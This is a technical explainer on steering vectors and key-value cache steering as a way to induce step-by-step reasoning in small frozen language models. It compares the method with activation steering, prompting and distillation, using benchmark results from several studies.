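# Transferring chain-of-thought reasoning to small models by steering instead of fine-tuning or prompting

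## Reasoning in steps, distillation and steering vectors

A language model is a program that continues text, and on many problems it answers more accurately if it first writes out intermediate steps. Small models cost far less to run than large ones but reason less reliably, so researchers try to make small models work through problems as large ones do. Supervised distillation changes the weights of the small model (the *student*) by training it on worked solutions from a larger one (the *teacher*). Prompting puts an instruction or some worked examples before the question. A more recent technique adds a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the student's internal state while the student runs, without changing the weights or the prompt.

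### Answering in steps

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained, added the 6 new ones to get 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

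Only the prompt differed between the two runs. Both prompts opened with a solved problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. One prompt included only the answer, 11, while the other also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. A prompt with worked examples before the question is a *few-shot prompt*. A *step-by-step prompt* has no examples, only an instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

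Wei and colleagues also tested whether writing out the steps helps only because producing more text gives the model more computation. When models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. Giving the reasoning after the answer did not help either. So the steps need meaningful content, and they have to come before the answer. These tests used models with 137 and 540 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for small ones, but they are a reason to be careful with any method whose most visible effect is longer output.

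In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting improved results on word problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. That limit no longer holds, as a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 solves about 46% of such problems without a special prompt.

### Small models, base and instruction-tuned

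"Small" models here have roughly 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The central study, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025), covers that whole range with SmolLM2 (360 million), Qwen2 (0.5 billion), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion), Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). It also includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama as a check on larger models.

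Developers build such models in two stages. They first pre-train a network on massive amounts of unlabelled text, typically by having it predict the next word (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). The resulting *base* model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Further training on instructions and good responses turns it into an *instruction-tuned* model, which answers the question instead.

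The difference matters for reading the experiments because Belitsky and colleagues steered only instruction-tuned models, which explain their answers without being told to. The unsteered one-billion-parameter Llama wrote about 122 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. In one published example, it names its choice in the first line and then justifies it, an order that did not improve accuracy in the 2022 experiments. With steering, it discusses the plants, the soil and the water before choosing. Both answers were correct. The experiments therefore often compare two kinds of explanation, and seldom an explanation with a bare answer.

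### Inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model splits its input into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a *hidden state*, a vector that holds what the model has computed about that position so far. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the change from one layer to the next as

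$$h_l = h_{l-1} + m_l + \sum_j a_{lj}$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $m_l$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and $a_{lj}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head, a component that brings in information from other positions. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. Steering relies on this by adding one more vector to the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

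Attention works as follows. Each head multiplies a token's hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these for all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ gives a score for every query against every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If a token's query scores 2 against one key and 0 against another, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the average of the values under these weights. A token's key therefore governs how much it contributes to later tokens, and its value governs what it contributes.

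In a language model, a mask sets the attention weight of all later positions to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore stay the same as the model appends text. As *InfoFlow KV* (2026) explains, the model stores them at every layer, in the *key-value cache*, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides a run into two phases. During *prefill*, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During *decode*, it generates one token at a time, reading the whole cache at each step and appending one new key and value per layer. The paper estimates that the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama-type model takes up about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

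While generating a 300-token answer, the model reads the stored keys and values of each prompt token about 300 times, so changing one token's keys and values before generation starts can affect everything that follows. *Cache steering*, the method of Belitsky and colleagues, makes such a change at a single prompt token.

### Steering vectors

To make a steering vector, a researcher needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature wanted. Such a *contrastive pair* for reasoning looks much like the two tennis-ball prompts: the same examples, once with their working and once with the answers alone. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, records the internal state at a chosen layer and token, subtracts one from the other, and averages over many pairs:

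$$s_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)} \left[ f_l(p^+) - f_l(p^-) \right]$$

In this formula $p^+$ is the prompt with the feature, $p^-$ is the prompt without it, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $f_l$ is the state the model produces at layer $l$. Subtraction removes what the two prompts in a pair share, such as the question, and averaging reduces what is specific to one pair, such as an arithmetic problem about tennis balls. If two pairs gave the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average would be (2, 0), which keeps only the part they have in common.

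To use the vector, the researcher adds it to the hidden state during a new run:

$$h_l^* = h_l + c\,s_l$$

The number $c$ is the *steering strength*. At zero the model behaves as usual, and if $c$ is too large the text deteriorates. The formula doesn't specify the layer, the tokens to alter or the value of $c$, so researchers usually try a grid of settings. *Activation steering*, the standard form, adds the vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer, usually at every token the model generates. A vector that comes from averaging is an *extracted vector*. A *trained vector* comes from gradient descent, which ordinarily adjusts a model's weights but here adjusts only the vector.

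The average picks up everything that differs systematically between the two sets of prompts. Prompts that show their reasoning are also longer, more formal and full of words like "so" and "therefore", and an extracted vector could carry any of these differences. It may also fail to capture the intended feature at all. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested extracted vectors for 36 behaviours in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions. Steering was unreliable for many behaviours, and earlier work that Braun reviews had found individual inputs on which it did nothing or had the opposite of the intended effect. An average gain on a benchmark can hide many such failures.

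### Where the technique came from

The term *steering vector* dates from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), which froze a language model and trained one vector per sentence to make the model produce that sentence. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced *activation addition*, which requires no training. It subtracts the hidden states for one prompt from those for another, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds the scaled difference to the hidden states in a new run. A single pair gives a noisy vector, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Belitsky and colleagues compare their own method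 with this version, *contrastive activation addition*.

Another line of work looked for where a model stores the task it infers from the examples in a few-shot prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the hidden state at one token of a few-shot prompt and inserted it into a run with no examples. The model kept 80–90% of its few-shot accuracy, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. The term *task vector* had earlier meant a direction in weight space, and some papers still use it that way. The *function vectors* of Todd and colleagues sum the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. Adding one raised the accuracy of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on simple word tasks without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. *In-context vectors* are computed from contrastive examples and added at every layer. Brumley, Kwon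 and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, found that in-context vectors were better at changing tone and function vectors were better at exact tasks such as antonyms. They concluded that neither could replace worked examples in general.

All of these successes involve one-word answers, a topic or a tone. A chain of thought may run to 300 tokens, with each step depending on the last, so it is far from obvious that one fixed vector can help. Hendel and colleagues listed arithmetic reasoning among the things they had not tested.

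### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence consists of accuracy on eight sets of questions. The last column gives roughly what a model would score by guessing.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps | about 0% |
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions | about 0% |
| ARC-Challenge | Grade-school science questions, mostly with four options | 25% |
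| CommonsenseQA | Questions on everyday knowledge with five options | 20% |
| PIQA | Choosing the better of two ways to do a physical task | 50% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional questions with up to ten options | a little over 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options | 25% |
| AIME | A US mathematics contest of 15 problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999 | about 0% |

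Guessing rates matter most for the smallest students. In tests by Belitsky and colleagues, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model without steering scored 24.3% on ARC-Challenge, 19.7% on CommonsenseQA and 50.4% on PIQA. These scores are all within a percentage point of chance, so a change of a point or two is weak evidence about reasoning. The one-billion-parameter Llama scored well above chance on all three, at 54%, 54% and 65%. AIME has a different weakness, which is that each exam has 15 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

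### The question in dispute

If a steering vector makes a small model write out its reasoning, and the model then answers more questions correctly, what caused the improvement?

Belitsky and colleagues attribute at least part of the steered student's reasoning to its teacher, GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. They build their vectors from GPT-4o's worked solutions and hold that the vectors can distill its style of reasoning into the student without changing the student's weights or prompt. If they are right, the details of the teacher's solutions matter, and vectors built from solutions in a different style should make the student reason in that style.

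A rival view is that steering only releases reasoning the small model already has. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, made a steering vector without a teacher. They ran a model on about 300 questions, once with an instruction to think step by step and once with an instruction to answer immediately, and took the average difference between its hidden states. The steered model did about as well as one with a step-by-step prompt. This suggests that using a teacher's solutions may be an indirect way to activate an ability the student already has. The two views are partly compatible, since the form of the reasoning could come from the teacher and the ability from the student. Belitsky and colleagues themselves write that small models may have latent reasoning abilities that need to be activated.

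Others would say that training or prompting is better than steering, whatever the vector contains. Supervised distillation can adjust every weight in the student, so it might teach the student steps it could not perform before, which a single fixed vector seems unlikely to do. A step-by-step prompt adds only a few tokens and requires no search for the right layer or strength. On this view, outperforming an unsteered model is weak evidence for steering. Steering must also outperform the step-by-step prompt and, on problems the student cannot solve with any prompt, come close to the results of training.

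## The view that a vector can carry a teacher's reasoning style

Belitsky and colleagues start from the finding that reinforcement learning can make a large model reason well, and that supervised distillation can then pass much of that ability to a small one. They conclude that triggering a chain of thought in a small model is not enough, because the style of the reasoning also matters. If they are right, making a small model reason in its teacher's style could bring some of the benefit of distillation without a training run. The conclusion is open to doubt because distillation changes the small model's abilities as well as its style, and the benefit could come from either.

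Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) based their account of how a vector could carry a style on few-shot prompting. When a prompt contains worked examples, the cache holds the keys and values of those examples, and the model attends to them while it writes its answer. In *KV Cache Steering for Inducing Reasoning in Small Language Models*, the first version of the paper, they hoped to transfer the style of the examples without including the examples themselves, by adding vectors extracted from such prompts to the cache.

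### From GPT-4o's text to a vector

Belitsky and colleagues first give GPT-4o questions from a benchmark's training set, each with its correct answer, and instruct it to write the reasoning steps that lead to that answer. Supplying the answers keeps wrong ones out of the data, but the explanations may still contain faulty steps.

Belitsky and colleagues then build the contrastive pairs. Each prompt contains several solved examples, followed by an unanswered question and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The examples include GPT-4o's reasoning in the positive prompt but not in the negative one. To find examples that resemble the final question, they convert all the training questions into vectors with a small sentence-embedding model and take the nearest ones. Their final settings use 100 to 400 pairs, with 5 to 12 examples in each prompt.

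The student processes both prompts in each pair without generating any text. The researchers record its keys and values for each attention head in each layer at the last token of each prompt, which is often a line break after the word "assistant". They subtract the negative prompt's keys and values from the positive prompt's and average the differences over all pairs, which gives one key vector and one value vector per head in each layer.

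GPT-4o contributes only text to this process. The vector represents how the student's internal state changes when it processes that text, so any part of GPT-4o's reasoning that does not affect the student's state cannot get into the vector. Each student also needs its own vectors, because the internal states of Llama and Qwen models are not interchangeable. Belitsky and colleagues also extracted separate vectors for each benchmark and did not test whether a vector from one benchmark works on another.

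### Editing the cache

To answer a new question, the student processes the prompt as usual and fills its cache. The researchers then change the stored values and keys of one token, at every layer $l$:

$$V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v \qquad\qquad K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k$$

Here $S_l^v$ and $S_l^k$ are the averaged differences, and $c^v$ and $c^k$ are the steering strengths for values and keys. After this single edit, generation runs normally.

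A toy case with two-dimensional values shows the arithmetic. Suppose two contrastive pairs give the value differences (1, 0) and (0, 3). Their average is (0.5, 1.5). With a strength of 6, a common setting in the experiments, the edit adds (3, 9) to the stored value. If a later token gives that position 5% of its attention, the output of the head shifts by 5% of (3, 9), which is (0.15, 0.45). A token that gives the position 20% of its attention gets a shift of (0.6, 1.8), and one that ignores the position gets no shift at all. In general, when the attention weights stay the same,

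$$o_t^* = o_t + \alpha_{t,p}\,c^v S^v$$

where $o_t$ is the head's output for token $t$ and $\alpha_{t,p}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to the edited position $p$. Activation steering has no such factor, as it adds the full vector to every generated token.

Editing a key, by contrast, changes the attention score of that position. Because attention weights sum to one, any attention the position gains comes from the others.

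The student computes the keys and values of the last prompt token in the same pass that predicts the first token of the answer, so an edit made after that pass comes too late to affect the first token. Belitsky and colleagues solve this by appending a neutral token, such as another line break, to the prompt. The token they want to edit is then second to last, and the student uses its edited version when predicting the first token of the answer. This changes the prompt by one character. The change probably has little effect, but many of the gains are also small, and the main comparison has no run with the extra token and no vector, which would have shown whether the character matters on its own.

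### Why the last prompt token

Belitsky and colleagues chose the token by experiment. Steering worked best when they added the vectors to a token with the same role as the one the vectors came from. They describe such tokens as places where the model aggregates information about the prompt.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) makes it plausible that a vector can carry a teacher's reasoning style. It reports that during prefill, models store conclusions about a piece of the prompt on later "aggregator" tokens, and use those tokens when generating the answer. Editing an aggregator token would then affect the answer even if the model never attended to the original text again.

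Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested more directly what a cache can carry. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours, one at a time, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Each original model then generated answers from its fine-tuned version's cache. Conventions such as answering in German generally transferred, as did writing out a chain of thought when the prompt said not to. New skills, such as extracting records in JSON format, mostly did not.

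This supports the claim that stored keys and values can make a model reason in steps. The support for editing only the last token is weaker. Loos and Eberle copied the cache of the whole prompt. When they extended the copy token by token in a Qwen model, the outputs moved a good way towards the fine-tuned model's while the copy was still within the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Copying the last prompt token shifted the outputs further, by a moderate amount for most conventions. Loos and Eberle also suggest that fine-tuning of this kind activates behaviour the original model can already express, which fits the rival view at least as well.

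### Accuracy against the unsteered student

Belitsky and colleagues tested six students on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and PIQA, which makes 24 combinations. They ran each one with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and again with sampling, where it picks at random according to the probabilities. They averaged the sampling results over five runs. The table shows how much steering changed the students' accuracy, in percentage points.

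| Benchmark | Students that improved, greedy | Average change, greedy | Students that improved, sampling | Average change, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6 of 6 | +2.6 | 5 of 6 | +1.4 |
| PIQA | 5 of 6 | +1.6 | 5 of 6 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 of 6 | +1.0 | 3 of 6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K | 4 of 6 | +0.1 | 1 of 6 | −0.4 |
| All four | 20 of 24 | +1.3 | 14 of 24 | +0.6 |

Under greedy decoding, the pattern is fairly convincing. If steering had no effect and each comparison were a coin flip, 20 or more improvements in 24 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. This somewhat overstates the evidence because the comparisons share models and benchmarks, so they are not independent. Under sampling, 14 or more improvements would occur by chance about one time in four. Belitsky and colleagues describe the sampling results as consistent improvement or parity with the baseline.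 That is generous, because the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 lost 3.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.1 on ARC-Challenge, and the one-billion-parameter Llama lost 2.5 on PIQA.

Most of the individual gains are too small to mean much alone. ARC-Challenge has about 1,200 questions, so an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, though comparing results question by question would be more precise. The best case was the three-billion-parameter Llama, which rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge and from 69.4% to 73.3% on PIQA.

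Tuning could account for some of the difference between the two modes. Belitsky and colleagues searched for good strengths, numbers of pairs and numbers of examples separately for each of the 24 combinations, but they do not say which questions they used. Picking the setting with the best of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If they tuned with greedy decoding, that bias would mostly inflate the greedy scores.

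GSM8K is the only one of the four benchmarks that consists of multi-step arithmetic, so better reasoning should help most there, but steering did almost nothing. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the students were trained on GSM8K problems and already write out their steps without help. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the gains come from questions where the student would otherwise have reasoned less, and that there is little evidence so far that steering improves reasoning the student would have done anyway.

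Two published examples from the one-billion-parameter Llama show what steering changes. The first question is how a college short of parking spaces should apply a "universal systems model". Without steering, the student immediately chose to restrict access to the car parks and then justified that choice. With steering, it went through gathering data, asking the community, building a car park and gathering more data, and it picked the correct option, which lists those steps in that order. The second question is how the invention of the windshield wiper helped people. The unsteered student correctly answered that it made driving in bad weather safer. The steered student reasoned that wipers saved drivers from repeatedly stopping and starting, and then chose the option that they kept people from driving too fast.

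The wiper answer also points to a measurement problem. In multiple-choice tasks, the researchers append "So the correct choice is" to the student's text and extract a letter from what follows, using 12 search patterns and some fallbacks. If these all fail, they force the student to produce one of the valid letters. They acknowledge that extraction errors are still common, and that students sometimes reason their way to the right answer but give the wrong letter. These errors could make steering look more or less effective than it is.

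### A larger model and harder questions

The second version of the paper added tests with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Steering raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 93.5% on ARC-Challenge, from 40.4% to 45.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 66.2% to 73.6% on a subset of MATH. A model gains little from reasoning in steps if it gets the steps wrong, and Belitsky and colleagues suggest that limited ability is why the small models gained less than the large one did on GPQA and MATH.

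With steering, the model answered nine more of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, but a step-by-step prompt produced the same score. The gain on MATH is the largest in the paper, and the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy there. The MATH gain is also the clearest sign that steering can help with multi-step mathematics, in contrast to GSM8K. However, it comes from one model on part of one benchmark, and that model is far larger than the students the method is meant for.

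### Against activation steering

Cache steering scored higher than contrastive activation addition in 19 of the 24 greedy comparisons, by about 1.1 points on average. For a fair comparison, Belitsky and colleagues extracted the activation vectors from the same kind of prompts, using 200 pairs with five examples each. They tried three strengths at several middle layers, chose the best combination on a subset of the data, and added the vector to every generated token.

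Activation steering was a fairly weak baseline. It improved on the unsteered student in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.3 points. Its one large gain was on GSM8K with the half-billion-parameter Qwen2, which went from 17.4% to 23.8%, while cache steering reached only 18.0%. The two methods also differed in more than where the vector was added. Cache steering edited every layer, whereas activation steering edited only one, and Belitsky and colleagues tuned the number of pairs and examples only for cache steering. The result shows that their version of cache steering beat their version of activation steering, but it does not establish whether the cache is a better place for a vector than the hidden state.

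Cache steering has a clearer advantage in speed. On one H100 graphics processor, the unsteered model and the cache-steered model both took about 10 milliseconds per token, and activation steering took about 15. The gap was wider with 16 questions at a time. Cache steering should add almost no time, since it makes one edit before generation starts. The 50% overhead for activation steering is more surprising, because adding one vector takes very little arithmetic for a model with a billion weights. Most of the extra time probably comes from the general-purpose software library that intercepts the model at every step, and a custom implementation might remove much of it. These figures are per token, and steered answers are longer, so a complete answer still takes more time than without steering.

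Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, found a similar advantage over methods that change the attention weights directly. Their method edits cached values once and keeps the normal speed. Editing the weights made generation up to 2.4 times slower, because fast attention software never stores the full table of weights and a slower routine has to be used at every step.

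### Sensitivity to the settings

Belitsky and colleagues present stability as another advantage. They varied one setting at a time for the one-billion-parameter Llama on ARC-Challenge:

- With 100 to 1,000 contrastive pairs, accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 55.7%.
- With one worked example per prompt it was 55.8%, and with three it was 52.4%.
- Key strengths between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, with a best score of 56.4% at 0.3.
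- Value strengths between 1 and 10 gave a peak of 55.0% at 6, and accuracy fell below 52% for strengths above 8.

The researchers use "robustness" to mean that the output did not collapse at any of these settings. But the unsteered student scored 53.7% on this benchmark, which is in the middle of these ranges. Using three examples instead of one turned a two-point gain into a one-point loss. The choice of settings affects accuracy about as much as the choice to steer.

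The best value strength also varied between benchmarks, falling between 1 and 3 on GSM8K and between 4 and 10 on the other three. A user with a new kind of question would need some labelled examples to find a suitable strength. In a separate experiment on reasoning styles, Belitsky and colleagues did not tune the strength for each style, and one vector made the smallest student repeat "Strategy:" in a loop in half of its answers.

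### Keys or values

Cache steering has a key vector and a value vector, but the key strength is zero in 23 of the 24 final settings. The exception is Qwen2 on CommonsenseQA, where it is 0.2. In practice, the method almost always edits only the values of one token.

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, proposes that keys are hard to steer because current models record a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on that position. They do not rotate values. Suppose a token's key is (1, 0) before rotation, and the model rotates it by 90 degrees in one prompt and not at all in another. The stored keys are then (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their difference is (−1, 1), even though the token has the same content in both prompts. When Pustovit added differences to both keys and values at a strength of 1, only 27% of the model's outputs were still valid code.

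The problem should affect cache steering too. Prompts that include reasoning are longer than those without it, so the last tokens of a pair are at different positions, and standard software stores keys after rotation. The averaged key difference therefore mixes the effects of reasoning and position. This may be why the search for good settings nearly always ended at zero.

Pustovit got better results by steering only the values. The vectors came from pairs of careful and careless code samples, and the score counted signs of careful programming on a scale from 0 to 9. Steering raised the score from 0.6 to 1.9 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 1.5 to 2.5 for a Llama of the same size. Putting example code in the prompt gave scores of 3.7 and 3.8, respectively. Steering the middle third of the layers produced the whole effect in Qwen3 and most of it in Llama, while steering the last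 third had no effect, so editing every layer may be unnecessary.

Zeng and colleagues also prefer to edit values, because changing one value changes only that position's contribution to a head's output, whereas changing a key redistributes attention over all positions. Their method multiplies the values of a system instruction by a factor above one and those of a conflicting user request by a factor below one. In one test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama followed the system instruction 83.5% of the time with this edit and 6.8% without it. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied ordinary activation steering in *What Drives Representation Steering?* and found that vectors that switch a model's refusals on or off act mainly through values. Holding all attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced the effect by only about 9%.

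Other studies from the same year suggest the opposite. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiplied the cached keys or values of an instruction to make a model follow it more closely, and multiplying the keys consistently worked better. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examined looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on tasks that involve following links in a graph. Full steering gave 251 correct answers out of 256, copying only the attention pattern from a steered run into an unsteered one gave 248, and copying only the values gave none.

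These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kang and Kim wanted the model to pay more attention to text already in the prompt, and a graph task depends on attending to the right place at each step. Keys suit both purposes because they help determine where a model attends. Multiplying a key also preserves its rotation, which avoids the problem Pustovit found. Cache steering has to supply the influence of worked examples that are missing from the prompt, and values are the natural place for that. No one seems to have compared keys and values for reasoning vectors with the rotation removed, so the poor results for keys may reflect how Belitsky and colleagues computed the difference more than what keys can do.

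### Whether the effect builds up across layers

Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering is stable because its edits do not compound. Activation steering adds a vector to a hidden state at every token, and each addition passes through all later layers, so small changes can build up until the text deteriorates. They argue that the model does not process cached keys and values any further, so cache steering can edit them at all layers without this buildup.

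The edited token's stored value at layer 10 does not depend on the edit at layer 9, because the model computed both values before either was edited. But the effects of the edits accumulate in the tokens that come after. A new token reads the edited value at layer 1, which changes its hidden state. That changed state goes into layer 2, where the token also reads the second edited value, and so on to the top layer. In the toy case, each layer shifted a head's output by (0.15, 0.45). In a 16-layer model such as the one-billion-parameter Llama, the same shift at every layer would add up to (2.4, 7.2), before counting how each layer reacts to its altered input.

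The effect also spreads from token to token. The model computes each new token's keys and values from its altered hidden state and adds them to the cache, where later tokens attend to them. The words it writes under the edit's influence also become part of the text it continues. The claim in the first version of the paper that cache steering leaves queries unchanged has the same weakness, because at every layer above the first, new tokens' queries come from hidden states that the edit has already altered.

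Kang and Kim note that steering a layer changes the input of every layer after it, and they use this effect to rank layers by how much an edit at each one disturbs all the others. As they steered more layers, the total change in the model's internal states grew steadily. Their experiments scaled keys instead of adding to values, but an edited value reaches later layers by the same route.

Cached edits and activation steering still differ in degree. According to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a vector added to the hidden state alters queries, keys, values and the output of the feed-forward network all at once. A cached edit has to pass through attention, which scales it down by the share of attention that the position receives. If that share is 5%, an edit of strength 6 has an effect of 0.3 on that head. This scaling probably explains the stability better than the absence of build-up does, and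 it implies that a large enough strength should cause the same damage as in activation steering. Pustovit observed such damage after editing cached values in Qwen3, where all outputs were valid code at a strength of 2 but only 20% were at a strength of 3. Llama stayed reliable at higher strengths, with 93% valid at 5 and 27% at 7.

### Later versions and later work

Belitsky and colleagues posted two versions of the paper, in July and September 2025, with the same main results. In the second, they added the 70-billion-parameter model and changed the title's subject from inducing reasoning in small models to controlling frozen models in general. They also wrote that the worked solutions could come from existing human annotations as well as from a teacher, which makes the teacher less essential to the method. Loos and Eberle still cited the work as a preprint in October 2026. There seem to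 be no public reviews or independent replications, so the accuracy figures above all come from one group.

*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor, and it passes on more of the teacher's content. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a much stronger OpenAI model, to read five example problems per subject and write general advice on how to approach such problems, without any equations or answers. They ran this advice through the model they wanted to steer and attached the resulting keys and values to its cache at a few selected layers. The model gets a series of entries instead of one averaged vector, and each new token can attend to the relevant ones. They also store the keys before rotation, which avoids the position problem.

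On a set of university-level physics problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 73.9% without help, 75.4% with the advice in its prompt and 76.9% with the advice in its cache. The three-point gain from the cache is larger than the average gain Belitsky and colleagues report, and the problems are harder. But the comparison is loose because the model is much bigger than their student models, and the cache entries hold specific advice from the teacher rather than an average over hundreds of examples.

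## The view that steering only releases reasoning the small model already has

In the method of Belitsky and colleagues, the teacher supplies only text. The vector is made from the student's own activations, and once it is in the cache, the student generates its answer with unchanged weights. If the student then solves a problem it used to get wrong, on this view it could already do the reasoning and only needed a push towards writing it out.

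### What can still come from the teacher's text

The argument holds for the teacher's weights, but it is weaker for the teacher's knowledge. A model turns any text it processes into its own activations. If a prompt contains a password, the student's activations will carry the password even though its weights never did. A worked solution could introduce an unfamiliar method in the same way.

Averaging probably removes most of the detail that is specific to a few solutions. Suppose 4 of 200 worked solutions convert miles to kilometres before adding. The effect of that step on the student's state gets a weight of 2% in the average, while something all 200 solutions do, such as showing the working first, gets full weight. The value vectors for the one-billion-parameter Llama also contain only 8,192 numbers (16 layers, 8 value heads per layer, 64 numbers per head), and the same numbers are used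 for every question on a benchmark, so they can't hold the steps of any particular solution.

The teacher's text can therefore contribute features that most of its solutions share, such as order, length and connecting words. It might also contribute a general habit, such as checking every option in a multiple-choice question, which could well raise accuracy. If a student model has the knowledge to compare four options but usually stops at the first plausible one, it is partly a matter of definition whether a vector that makes it continue teaches it to reason or releases reasoning it already had.

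A direct test of this view would compare vectors built from GPT-4o's solutions with vectors built from the student model's own. Belitsky and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the best evidence comes from studies that used no teacher model.

### Vectors made without a teacher

The 297 questions that Zhang and Viteri used included 100 from GSM8K, 125 from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam and the predecessor of MMLU-Pro) and 72 from a collection of varied puzzles. The model wrote one answer to each question step by step and one immediately, and they averaged its hidden states at one layer over the token positions. For a question $q$, the vector is

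$$v(q) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[a_t(q_{\text{CoT}})\right] - \mathbb{E}_t\left[a_t(q_{\text{direct}})\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, and the final vector is the average of $v(q)$ over all questions. In cache steering, the activations come from a prompt full of reasoning that the student did not write. Here they come from the model's own attempts, so whatever reasoning the vector represents is the model's own.

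Zhang and Viteri added the vector at a middle layer, either once during the prompt or at every generated token. For Llama, adding it once needed a strength of 20, while adding it at every token needed a strength of 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step prompt | 73.9 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 69.8 |
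| Llama 3 8B, vector added once | 79.2 | 64.2 | 81.2 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, vector at every token | 78.3 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B, step-by-step prompt | 50.7 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B, vector added once | 51.4 | 48.2 | 66.6 | 38.7 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B, vector at every token | 48.2 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 51.4 |

On average, a vector made from the model alone did slightly better than the prompt. Zhang and Viteri write that steering beat the prompt on all four benchmarks for Mistral, but they count a benchmark as a win if either of two ways of adding the vector beat the prompt, and neither way did so on more than three.

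A bigger problem is that the table has no row for the models with neither prompt nor vector, so it can't show how much the vector raised accuracy. Both models are instruction-tuned and often explain their answers anyway. In one published example, four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team to a tournament, and each team has five players and a coach. Without steering, Mistral worked out that each team has 6 people, multiplied by 4 schools and got 24. With steering, it added the two teams first and got 48, which is correct. Both answers show their steps, so the vector changed the content of the steps.

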